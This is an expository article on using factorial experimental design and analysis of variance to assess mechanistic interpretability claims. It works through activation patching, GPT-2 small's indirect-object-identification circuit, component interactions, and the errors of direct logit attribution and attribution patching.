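# Experimental design and analysis of variance for interpretability claims

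## Patching, probing and the factorial experiment

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers change part of a network, often one small part at a time, and infer what that part does from the change in the output. Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates developed much of the design of experiments, a branch of statistics, in the 1920s and 1930s at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, to learn how crops respond to several treatments at once. In both fields, the effect of one cause can depend on another. A fertilizer may raise the yield of one variety of wheat and do little for another, and a part of a network may look unimportant because another part compensates when it fails.

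A *factor* is a variable that the experimenter sets, and its *levels* are the values it takes. Two factors *interact* if the effect of one changes with the level of the other. Without interactions, the effects are *additive*, meaning that the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects. A *factorial experiment* tests the combinations of the factors' levels, and the *analysis of variance* (ANOVA) then divides the variation in the results among the factors, their interactions and error.

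### Inside a transformer

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Most language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, which starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

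The layers alternate between two types. An attention layer has several *attention heads* that work in parallel, each moving information from some token positions to others. A head's attention pattern, a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, determines where the information comes from. A head "attends" to the tokens with large weights. An *MLP layer* (multilayer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

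Elhage and colleagues' framework treats the heads of a layer as independent and additive. This describes exactly how their outputs enter the residual stream, but their effects on the final answer need not add. Later layers take the whole sum as input and respond to it nonlinearly, so the effect of changing an early head can depend on the other heads' outputs.

### A test case: Mary, John and the drink

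Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object (IO). "John" is the subject (S), and its two occurrences are labelled S1 and S2. Wang and colleagues named the task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in random names, places and objects. IOI is still used as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives two reasons: the answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy, and the templates vary along controlled dimensions.

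The usual outcome measure is the *logit difference*, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, and it gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The average probability of the right name was still only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to other words.

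Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure more than the alternatives. It cancels out whatever raises both names' logits equally, such as the parts of the model that only predict that a name comes next. It is also close to a linear function of the residual stream, unlike probability. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. However, a change that damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like an improvement.

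### Activation patching

*Activation patching* replaces a component's output during one run of the model with its output from a run on another prompt. A component is any part the researcher can change separately, such as a head or an MLP layer. The method needs a *clean* prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a matched *corrupted* prompt, which does not. For the sentence about Mary and John, the corrupted version might be "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to".

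The researcher runs the model on one of the two prompts and stores its activations, then runs it on the other prompt, replacing one component's output with the stored one. The rest of the model recomputes from there, and the researcher records the new logit difference before repeating the process for the next component. *Noising* patches a corrupted activation into a clean run to find components whose loss breaks the behaviour. *Denoising* patches a clean activation into a corrupted run to find components that restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods can pick out different components.

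Patching results depend on the choice of corrupted prompt. Replacing all three names with unrelated ones removes the repetition. Making Mary the repeated name instead changes only which name is repeated, so components that detect repetition regardless of the name may show no effect.

Two other methods are closely related to activation patching. *Ablation*, or knocking out, replaces a component's output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. *Path patching*, which Wang and colleagues introduced, lets the replaced output reach only selected later components while the other heads stay frozen at their original values. This separates a head's direct influence from its influence through other heads.

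### The heads of the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits with path patching to find a *circuit*, a subset of the network responsible for the behaviour. The circuit consists of 26 heads in seven groups. It finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the one left over. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role |
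|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about S onto the token that follows S1 |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At S2, attend back to S1 and signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, using what the Previous Token heads wrote |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Bring the signal from S2 to the end of the prompt and turn the Name Movers' attention away from S |
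| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Write against the name they attend to, lowering the logit difference |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Matter little normally; take over when the Name Movers are absent |

The evidence for the Name Movers is direct. On average, they put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. When Wang and colleagues fed them a name and examined what their weights would output, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

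Then the team knocked out all three Name Movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had changed their behaviour to compensate. Wang and colleagues selected the eight strongest that belonged to no other group and called them Backup Name Movers. They suspect this compensation arises from dropout, a training method that disables random parts of the network, but they did not test this. The Negative Name Movers also became less negative after the knockout. So the 5% is a poor measure of what the Name Movers contribute in an intact model.

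The circuit as a whole is a good but incomplete account. It keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference when everything outside it is knocked out. But a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal made the logit differences of the circuit and the full model differ by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect.

### Probes, and three kinds of claim

A *probe* is a simple classifier, or a single direction, fitted to a model's activations to read out some property. A researcher could test whether the residual stream at the end of an IOI prompt encodes which name came first by collecting that vector for many prompts, labelling each by name order, fitting a linear classifier on some of them and scoring it on the rest. High accuracy shows that a linear classifier can extract the information, but the model itself may never use it. To test whether it does, the researcher has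 to intervene.

Interpretability researchers use these tools to make three kinds of claim. The first is about how much a component matters, for example that knocking it out lowers the logit difference by 5%. The second is that a particular part of the model represents a particular property, which can be supported by probes or by patches that change only one property of the prompt. The third is about the route through which a component affects the output, as when Wang and colleagues claim that the S-Inhibition heads act on the answer through the Name Movers' attention. In each case, the result could change if some other part of the model or prompt were different.

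### Fisher against the single question

Field experimenters in the 1920s often said that an experiment should address few questions at a time, ideally one. Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, called this view "wholly mistaken". He argued that one question often can't be answered until another has been considered.

Yates (1935) quoted the passage in *Complex Experiments* and added an example. Suppose a country adopts a new crop, as England had recently adopted sugar beet. One group of experimenters compares varieties at a fixed level of fertilizer, while another tests fertilizers on whichever variety it thinks best. After three years the first group announces a better variety, so the fertilizer results now concern a variety that nobody will grow. The second group can reply that the variety trials used a level of fertilizer it would never recommend. Perhaps all varieties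 respond alike to fertilizer and no harm is done, but neither group has any evidence of that. Growing every variety at every level of nitrogen would have shown whether they do.

Wang and colleagues found a close parallel in the IOI study. GPT-2 small still did the task well when they knocked out any single MLP layer except the first, but it could not do the task at all when they knocked out all the later MLP layers together. Judging by the single knockouts alone, eleven of the twelve MLP layers would have seemed irrelevant.

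*Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026), a historical review, identifies four benefits of factorial experiments that Fisher described in his 1935 book on the design of experiments. They reveal interactions, which no series of single-factor experiments can do, because detecting an interaction requires testing A both with and without B. They give more precision for the same number of observations because every observation is used in every comparison. Their conclusions apply more widely because they held while the other factors varied. They can also include subsidiary factors that would not justify their own experiment.

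The gain in precision is the least obvious of these, and Yates explained it with a weighing problem. Someone has seven light objects and an apparatus that needs a zero correction. Weighing each object alone and the apparatus once empty takes eight weighings. Eight weighings of suitably chosen groups, with each object present in four of them, give every weight with a quarter of the variance. This works because weights add, with no interactions between objects. Yates warned that cases where interactions are certainly negligible are "rather rare".

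### The dispute over interactions

Walwyn and colleagues recount that, in the discussion of Yates's paper, the statistician Jerzy Neyman objected that experimenters want to know the effect of one treatment with the others held at a stated level (a *simple effect*), while a factorial experiment is good at estimating the effect averaged over those levels (a *main effect*). The two can differ a great deal when treatments interact, and in an experiment of ordinary size the interaction may be too small to detect but large enough to mislead. Yates replied that nobody had claimed the two effects were identical, and that only a factorial experiment could have revealed the interaction. In 1937 he criticized experimenters who vary one factor and guess at the rest.

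The same dispute arose again in medicine. In 1978 Richard Peto recommended factorial trials for getting "two independent answers for the price of one". A well-known factorial trial gave 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks streptokinase, aspirin, both or neither. The investigators assumed that the drugs' effects would add, and the effects on vascular deaths did appear additive. Later trialists generalized Peto's use of the design into a rule that factorial trials are suitable only where nobody expects an interaction.

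Walwyn and colleagues think the rule confuses the design with the quantity under study. An interaction biases the estimate of a drug's effect when given alone if the analysis pools patients with and without the other drug. But the factorial design estimates main effects and interactions efficiently whether or not the treatments interact. Their example is a trial of text messages to help people stop smoking, in which 41% of participants abstained with neither of two sets of messages, 43% with either set alone, and 31% with both. Averaged over the presence and absence of the other set, each set lowered abstinence, even though abstinence was slightly higher with either set alone than with neither.

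Neyman's worry about precision matters less for neural networks. A model run twice on the same prompt gives essentially the same output, and running thousands more prompts is easy, so most of the remaining variation comes from the choice of prompts. His other point still applies in full, because a claim that a head "matters by 5%" is incomplete without the state of the other heads.

### Components as factors

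In a patching experiment, each component is a factor whose levels are its clean and corrupted activations. Features of the prompt, such as its template, names and name order, are also factors. So are analysis choices, such as the value that replaces an ablated activation and the layer at which a researcher fits a probe. The outcome is the logit difference or the probe's accuracy. Noising components one at a time is a series of single-factor experiments in which every other component stays at its clean level. Denoising them one at a time is the same series with every other component corrupted.

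Wang and colleagues ran one experiment with a factorial design, though they didn't call it that. They had found that the S-Inhibition heads pass on two signals about the repeated name, one for its position in the sentence and one for its identity. They patched in these heads' outputs from specially constructed prompts, which let them leave the position signal intact or invert it, and leave the identity signal intact, randomize it or invert it. They measured the logit difference for all six combinations.

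| Identity signal | Position intact | Position inverted | Effect of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.55 | −0.99 | 4.54 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 | 4.41 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 | 4.93 |

The last column, the difference between the other two, is nearly constant. The position signal has an effect of between 4.4 and 4.9 whatever the identity signal, so the two effects are close to additive. Wang and colleagues could therefore summarize all six results as a sum of two effects, with a mean error of 7% of the baseline. They had to run the combinations to establish this. Additivity fails badly a few layers later in the same circuit, where the Backup Name Movers respond to the loss of the Name Movers.

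## Main effects and interactions in a two-by-two experiment

The smallest factorial experiment on a network varies two components, A and B, each either intact or removed. That gives four combinations, or *cells*. Let Y11 be the score with both components intact, Y10 the score with only A intact, Y01 the score with only B intact, and Y00 the score with both removed. The score might be the logit difference averaged over a thousand prompts.

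Component A has two simple effects. With B intact it adds Y11 − Y01 to the score, and with B removed it adds Y10 − Y00. The main effect of A is the average of these two numbers. The interaction, I, is the difference between them:

I = (Y11 − Y01) − (Y10 − Y00) = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00

The formula is symmetric in A and B, so B changes the effect of A by exactly as much as A changes the effect of B. The interaction is therefore a property of the pair. If I is zero, the effects are additive.

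Statisticians often halve this quantity, as do the textbook chapter *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* and lecture notes from Purdue University, so published interactions can differ by a factor of two. Halving makes the interaction a difference between two averages of two cells each, like a main effect. The unhalved I is easier to interpret in a patching experiment because it is the number of logits by which one component's effect changes when the other is removed.

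### Redundancy, AND, XOR and a plain sum

Suppose two heads perform the same function, so the score is 3 if either head is intact and 0 if both are removed (a logical OR). Removing one head leaves the score unchanged if the other is intact, but lowers it by 3 if the other is already gone. Each main effect is the average of 0 and 3, or 1.5, and the interaction is I = 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3.

ANOVA divides the variance of the four scores, which have a mean of 2.25 and a variance of 1.6875, into three parts. Each main effect contributes the square of half its size, 0.75² = 0.5625. The interaction contributes (I/4)², which is also 0.5625. Each head's main effect therefore accounts for a third of the variance, even though each head seems useless when knocked out alone, and the interaction accounts for the remaining third.

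The same arithmetic works for other rules. Under AND, the score is 3 only if both heads are intact. Under XOR, it is 3 if exactly one head is intact. Under a plain sum, each intact head adds 1.5.

| Rule | Y11 | Y10 | Y01 | Y00 | Cost of removing one head | Main effect of each head | I | Share of variance: A, B, interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
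| AND | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | +3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Sum | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −6 | 0, 0, 1 |

OR, AND and the plain sum have identical main effects, so a researcher who reported only main effects could not tell them apart. Variance shares don't separate OR from AND either, because squaring discards the sign of I. Removing one head at a time has different effects under the four rules, but these effects are misleading measures of importance. The two drops in score add up to 0 under OR and 6 under AND, although removing both heads lowers the score by 3 in either case. Under XOR, removing either head from the intact model raises the score by 3. The main effects are zero because each head raises the score when the other is absent and lowers it by the same amount when the other is present.

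GPT-2 small contains a milder case of the redundant pair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treated the three Name Movers of the IOI circuit as one component and the eight Backup Name Movers as another. The intact logit difference on its prompts was 2.57. Ablating the Name Movers reduced it by 0.28, ablating the backups by 0.30, and ablating both groups by 1.30. The interaction is 0.28 + 0.30 − 1.30 = −0.72. Ablating the Name Movers therefore reduces the logit difference by 0.28 when the backups are intact and by 1.00 when they are already ablated. Random sets of heads of matching size had roughly additive effects, so the interaction is not just a result of removing many heads at once.

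### Effects from a baseline and effects on average

A single knockout measures an effect from a *baseline*, the intact model, while a main effect is an average. Both describe the same four cells, and either description converts exactly into the other. For the redundant pair, let a and b equal 1 if the head is removed and 0 if it is intact. The baseline version is then

Y = 3 − 0·a − 0·b − 3·ab

For the averaged version, let s and t equal +1 if the head is intact and −1 if it is removed:

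Y = 2.25 + 0.75·s + 0.75·t − 0.75·st

Both formulas return 3, 3, 3 and 0. But anyone who reads off the coefficients for the individual heads will find zero in one formula and 0.75 in the other. (The 0.75 is half the main effect, because s moves two units between −1 and +1.)

The two versions measure different things, and biochemists also have to choose between them. *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* (Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan, 2016) applies both to three mutations, two in a protein and one in the short peptide it binds, using binding energies for all eight combinations. The peptide mutation weakened binding by 2.22 kilocalories per mole in the natural protein, but strengthened it by about 2.2 when both protein mutations were present. Averaged over the four possible states of the other two positions, it strengthened binding by 0.41.

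A chemist who wants to know what the mutation does to the natural protein needs the figure of 2.22. Someone who wants to know whether that position generally determines binding strength needs the average, which shows that it doesn't. Likewise, the baseline effect of a head predicts the result of deleting the head from the working model, while the main effect describes what the head contributes over a range of altered models.

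How useful an average is depends on the range it covers. Poelwijk and colleagues warn that most combinations of mutations across a whole protein would leave it unable to function, so an average over all of them would reveal little about natural proteins. The same problem arises in networks. Almost all the models in an equal-weight average over every subset of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would be missing about half their heads.

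### The IOI circuit and the other 118 heads

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) split all 144 of GPT-2 small's heads into two components, the 26 heads of the IOI circuit and the remaining 118, and measured all four cells. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts and ablated heads by patching in their activations from a corrupted prompt with three different names. The table gives the logit difference in each cell relative to the intact model.

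| | Other heads intact | Other heads ablated | Effect of having the other heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit intact | 0 | −1.44 | +1.44 |
| Circuit ablated | −4.75 | −3.68 | −1.08 |

(The figures are rounded, so the last row is off by 0.01.) If the effects were additive, ablating all 144 heads would cause a drop of 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19 logits. The actual drop was 3.68, which is less than the drop from ablating the circuit alone. The same was true of 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

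Vaidyanathan and colleagues report the interaction as −2.52 because they subtract the two separate losses from the joint loss. Calculated from scores, I is +2.52. Similarly, the redundant pair's −3 would become +3 if calculated from losses. Readers therefore need to know whether an interaction was calculated from scores or losses to interpret its sign.

The heads outside the circuit help by 1.44 logits when the circuit is intact, but push the model towards the wrong name by 1.08 logits when it is absent. Their main effect is the average of these two opposing effects, only 0.18 logits, so the heads could easily be mistaken for irrelevant. The usual test of a circuit ablates everything outside it and leaves the circuit intact, so here it would measure only the 1.44-logit effect. The four cells don't show which of the 118 heads are responsible, or whether the same heads help in one state and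 hurt in the other.

The interaction estimate is at least as precise as the three losses used to compute it. Its 95% confidence interval is ±0.08, the same as for ablating the other heads, compared with ±0.14 for ablating the circuit and ±0.15 for ablating everything. Every cell used the same prompts, so much of the variation between prompts cancels out. With separate prompts for each cell, the interval would have been more than ±0.2.

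### More than two components

With k components there are 2^k cells, and interactions can involve three or more components at once. The definition extends by inclusion and exclusion. Let cost(S) be the drop in the score from removing a set S. On costs, the two-way interaction of A and B is cost(AB) − cost(A) − cost(B). The three-way interaction is whatever remains of cost(ABC) after subtracting the three single costs and the three two-way interactions. Written out, it is

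cost(ABC) − cost(AB) − cost(AC) − cost(BC) + cost(A) + cost(B) + cost(C)

The same pattern extends to larger groups, with the sign switching each time the subsets get one member smaller. Gong and colleagues and Vaidyanathan and colleagues both apply this rule to attention heads. Under this rule, the effect of removing any set equals the sum of the effects of removing each member alone and the interactions of every pair, triple and larger group within the set.

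A three-way interaction is the amount by which a two-way interaction changes with a third factor. *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* gives a weight-loss example in which the factors are whether participants keep a food diary, increase their activity and receive home visits.

| | Neither | Diary only | Activity only | Diary and activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No home visits | 1.1 | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
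| Home visits | 1.8 | 2.6 | −1.1 | 0.4 |

Without home visits, the interaction of diary and activity is −0.4 − 1.0 + 0.3 + 1.1 = 0. With visits, it is 0.4 − 2.6 + 1.1 + 1.8 = 0.7. The three-way interaction is the difference, 0.7. An experimenter who tested diary and activity only on people without visits would correctly find no interaction between the two, but that finding wouldn't hold for people with visits.

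Patching k components one at a time fills k + 1 of the 2^k cells, one for the intact model and one for each removal. That is 4 of 8 cells for three heads, 27 of about 67 million for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, and 145 of roughly 2 × 10^43 for all 144 heads. Testing every pair of the 144 heads would take another 10,296 cells, each requiring a run over all the prompts. This is feasible for a small model, but it leaves out every interaction of three or more heads. Some experimental designs can estimate selected interactions without running every combination.

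Grouping is a crude way to reduce the number of cells. Dividing GPT-2 small's heads into the circuit and the rest requires only four cells, but the resulting interaction of −2.52 is the sum of all interactions, of any order, that include at least one head from each group. Large positive and negative terms may have cancelled in that sum.

### A common slip with three factors

With two factors, subtracting the single effects from the joint effect leaves the interaction. With three, the same subtraction leaves the sum of the three two-way interactions and the three-way interaction.

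In the weight-loss example, combining the diary, activity and home visits changes the result from 1.1 to 0.4, a difference of −0.7. Their single effects are −0.1, −1.4 and +0.7, which add up to −0.8. The remaining 0.1 is the sum of all the interactions. It is small because the two-way interactions of 0, +0.9 and −1.5 offset most of the three-way interaction of +0.7, not because there is little interaction.

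*Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (Katsoulis, Gomes and Bamia, 2020) explains to epidemiologists the difference between the total interaction among several factors and the highest-order term. Its example is the effect of smoking, obesity and low adherence to a Mediterranean diet on mortality among 15,903 Greek women. The total interaction was 1.20, in multiples of the risk for women with none of the three factors. The two-way terms were −0.30, −0.23 and −0.25, and the three-way term was 1.98. So any two of the risks together did less harm than the sum of their separate effects, while all three together did more. The confidence interval for the three-way term ran from 0.00 to 3.96, so the example is more useful for illustrating the calculation than for drawing conclusions about health. Pharmacologists have separate names for the two quantities. *Prevalence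 and patterns of higher-order drug interactions in Escherichia coli* calls the total a *net* interaction and the highest-order term an *emergent* one, and notes that they are the same when there are only two drugs.

This mistake still appears in work on language models. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested five OpenAI models on 164 programming problems under all 27 combinations of three output formats, three personas and three degrees of urgency. It defines the three-way interaction as the measured score minus the baseline and the three single effects, but that quantity is the sum of the three two-way interactions and the three-way interaction.

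In Jadhav and colleagues' GPT-4o results, the single effects of JSON output, a generic developer persona and moderate urgency predict that the model will solve 85.4% of the problems when all three are combined. It solved 84.8%, so they report a three-way interaction of −0.6 percentage points. Without the urgency, the single effects of JSON and the persona predict about 77%, and the model solved 75.0%. The two-way interaction of JSON and persona is therefore nearly −2 points, and the other terms inside the −0.6 must add up to more than +1. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the −0.6 about whether the three constraints interact beyond their pairs. The paper's main practical conclusion still holds, because the total deviation is the right quantity for testing whether single-constraint results predict the outcome of a combined prompt. The 27 conditions are also enough to calculate the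 proper three-way terms.

*SLA-YOLO* describes a neural network for detecting ships in radar images. The three factors are modules of the network, and the three-way interaction is the change in the interaction between two modules when the third is added. Each module improved accuracy on average, but all the two-way interactions were negative, so the modules partly duplicated one another's benefit.

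### Interactions between inputs that take many values

A head's output takes a different value on every prompt, rather than one of two settings, and the outputs of two heads may vary together. In *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (2023), MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris extended the idea of an interaction to this case. They consider any function f of several inputs, where an input can be a token or the output of a component. They remove an input by replacing it with a value drawn at random from its distribution over prompts.

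One of their measures describes the interaction on average. It compares the mean of f when x and y come from the same prompt with the mean of f when they come from two separately drawn prompts:

K(X, Y) = mean of f, drawn together − mean of f, drawn separately

If f(x, y) = xy, K is the mean of xy minus the product of the means of x and y, which is their covariance. For any other f, MacLeod and colleagues call K the *generalized covariance*. It is the two-input case of their *generalized cumulant product*.

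The *generalized Wick product* measures the interaction at one particular input, (x0, y0). It is the part of f(x0, y0) that remains after accounting for the overall mean of f, for what x0 contributes with y averaged out, and for what y0 contributes with x averaged out. For f(x, y) = xy, it works out as

(x0 − mean of x) × (y0 − mean of y) − covariance of x and y

Suppose that x and y are each 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Their product xy is an AND rule with a maximum score of 1. If x and y are independent, their covariance is zero, and K is also zero even though the function is an AND. In this case, the Wick product at (1, 1) is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which equals I/4, the interaction coefficient in the averaged two-by-two formula. With independent inputs, the Wick decomposition is the same as functional ANOVA, which divides a function into a mean, one-variable terms and interactions.

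Now suppose that x and y are always equal. The function is the same, but its inputs now vary together. Their covariance is 0.25, so K is 0.25. The Wick product at (1, 1) falls to 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, because the product of the inputs' deviations from their means equals their covariance there. K is zero for any function of independent inputs, so a value of zero doesn't show that the function is additive. If f is a sum, such as x + y, both measures are zero however the inputs are distributed.

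With three inputs, the Wick decomposition has eight terms, one for every subset of the inputs, as in a factorial experiment. The cumulant decomposition has five, one for every way of sorting the inputs into groups that are drawn together. Its three-way term is the mean of f with all three inputs drawn together, minus the three means with one pair drawn together and the third input drawn separately, plus twice the mean with all three drawn separately. For a product of three variables, this is the ordinary third-order cumulant, which extends covariance to three variables.

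In a companion post, MacLeod and colleagues point out that an experimenter who doesn't measure interactions is assuming they are zero. For a set of similar heads, they suggest a check that takes little compute, which is to ablate the whole set and compare the effect with the sum of the effects of the single ablations. A mismatch proves that some of the heads interact, but doesn't identify which ones. If the two match, either there are no interactions or the interactions cancel.

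## Which interpretability methods assume that effects add

Comparing the effect of ablating a set of heads together with the effects of ablating each head alone takes only one extra run. Many interpretability methods omit this comparison and treat the effects as additive. The transformer architecture seems to justify this, because every component adds its output to the residual stream, and later layers and the logits depend only on the stream. The components' effects on the output should therefore add too. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), a study of how language models recall facts, is more cautious about this last step and describes the map from the stream to the logits as "approximately linear".

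Both premises are true. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) tested the first in small language models by comparing the change in the stream across each layer block with the sum of the block's attention and MLP outputs. The median discrepancy was about one part in ten million, which is about the size of a rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. But the conclusion follows only if the later layers respond linearly to the stream. Squaring, for example, is also a function of a sum, but (3 + 4)² is 49, not 3² + 4² = 25.

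Three parts of a transformer are nonlinear. The first is *layer normalisation*, which rescales the stream before each attention layer, each MLP layer and the final logits. It subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a fixed scale and shift. (RMSNorm, a common variant, does not subtract the mean.) The standard deviation depends on everything in the stream, so each component affects how strongly later layers respond to all the others.

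In an attention layer, the score for an earlier position is the dot product of a *query* vector from the current position and a *key* vector from the earlier one. If one head writes to the query side and another to the key side, their effects on the score multiply. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, so raising the weight on one token lowers the weights on the others.

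MLP neurons respond nonlinearly to their inputs, often with roughly a threshold. For example, if a neuron outputs only the part of its input that exceeds 1, two heads that each supply an input of 1 produce no output separately but an output of 1 together, which is an AND rule.

### A numerical case with normalisation

Suppose the stream has two coordinates, the model divides it by its length (which is RMSNorm up to a constant factor), and the score is the first coordinate of the result. The token's embedding is (0, 9), component A adds (12, 0) and component B adds (0, 7).

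| Components intact | Stream | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | (12, 16) | 20 | 0.6 |
| A only | (12, 9) | 15 | 0.8 |
| B only | (0, 16) | 16 | 0 |
| Neither | (0, 9) | 9 | 0 |

B adds nothing to the coordinate that determines the score, but removing B from the intact model raises the score by 0.2 because the model then divides A's contribution by 15 instead of 20. The interaction is 0.6 − 0.8 − 0 + 0 = −0.2, even though both components write to the stream by addition.

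### Cognitive subtraction

Brain researchers debated the same assumption in the 1990s. In *cognitive subtraction*, researchers scan people during two tasks and subtract one scan from the other. As *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* explains, the tasks should have similar inputs and responses but differ in the mental processing in between. Researchers then attribute the difference in brain activity to the mental process that only one of the tasks requires.

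Friston and colleagues (1996) argued that this inference assumes *pure insertion*, meaning that adding a process to a task leaves the other processes unchanged. In experimental design terms, the added process must not interact with those already present. Suppose researchers look for the regions that retrieve names by scanning people as they view objects and as they name them, then subtracting the viewing scans from the naming scans. If people inspect objects more closely when naming them, a purely visual region will show up in the difference.

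Friston and colleagues proposed factorial designs to test the assumption of pure insertion. In this example, people could either name what they see or just say "yes", while viewing either objects or coloured shapes. If the effect of naming on a region differs between objects and shapes, the assumption fails for that region. Researchers kept using subtraction after this criticism, and the primer on near-infrared spectroscopy still calls it a "useful starting point" and presents interaction designs as a way to go further.

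### Direct logit attribution

*Direct logit attribution* divides a logit difference among the components that wrote to the stream. Let e be the embedding, c1, c2 and so on the components' outputs, and w the direction in the stream that raises the right answer's logit relative to its rival's. Let s be the normalisation scale on the prompt. Leaving aside constant terms,

logit difference = (w·e + w·c1 + w·c2 + …) / s

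The method credits component i with w·ci / s. This decomposition is arithmetically exact. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) summed the terms for Qwen and SmolLM3, and the totals matched the models' logit differences with a mean error of less than 0.05. Half of the direct contribution came from fourteen heads in Qwen and eight in SmolLM3.

The equation holds because s keeps its measured value. Removing a component changes s, so the component's credit may differ from the effect of removing it. In the numerical example, B gets a credit of 0, but removing it changes the score by 0.2.

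Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. For each head of GPT-2 small, they subtracted the head's output from the final stream, renormalised the stream and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. Over 1,000 passages of text, direct logit attribution differed from this *direct effect* by an average of 49% of the effect's typical size (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%).

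They then replaced the standard deviation in every normalisation layer with a constant and fine-tuned the model to recover its performance. The error fell to zero, as it must algebraically. A control model with the same amount of fine-tuning but unmodified normalisation layers had an error of 58%, so the fine-tuning doesn't explain the improvement.

*READ* (2026) describes the same problem in a video classifier. Rescaling the whole stream doesn't change the classifier's normalised output, so a component that only lengthens or shortens the stream should get no credit, but direct attribution still gives it some. The normalisation cancelled the effect of 32% to 44% of the readout direction.

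Even when measured exactly, a head's direct effect leaves out what later components do with its output. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that later heads can amplify or cancel the output, sometimes so strongly that the direct score has the wrong sign. Later MLP layers can also turn an output that looks irrelevant into one that favours the answer. These errors are worst for early heads, which have the most layers after them. *IG-Lens* (2026) points out that the credits assigned to components add up only in logits, not in probabilities.

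### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from the gradient of the score, which one backward pass through the model supplies. Let Y(a) be the score when the components have activations a1, a2 and so on, let δi be the change that patching makes to component i, and let gi be the gradient of the score with respect to that component. The method assumes that

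Y(a + δ) − Y(a) ≈ g1·δ1 + g2·δ2 + …

This is a first-order Taylor approximation. It assumes that each component's effect is proportional to the size of its patch and that components don't interact, since no term involves two of them. The leading error from both assumptions comes from the curvature of the score. A component's own curvature makes the estimate of its individual effect inaccurate, and the curvature between two components approximates their interaction, which the method omits.

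*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the estimates with exact activation patching, one component at a time. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient at several points between the original and patched activations. Zhang and Wang's correction adds the component's curvature, here in five steps.

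| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | Curvature correction, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 16.5% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 3.3% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | too costly | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 17.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 40.6% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 63.9% | 64.4% |

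Errors of this size can change which heads look important. Head 4.11 is one of the two Previous Token heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. Exact patching ranked it seventh, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th.

The error seems to come mainly from the later layers. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component itself, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Baroni and colleagues found that attribution patching was no more accurate on IOI in their version of GPT-2 small without layer normalisation, so the remaining candidates are attention and the MLP layers.

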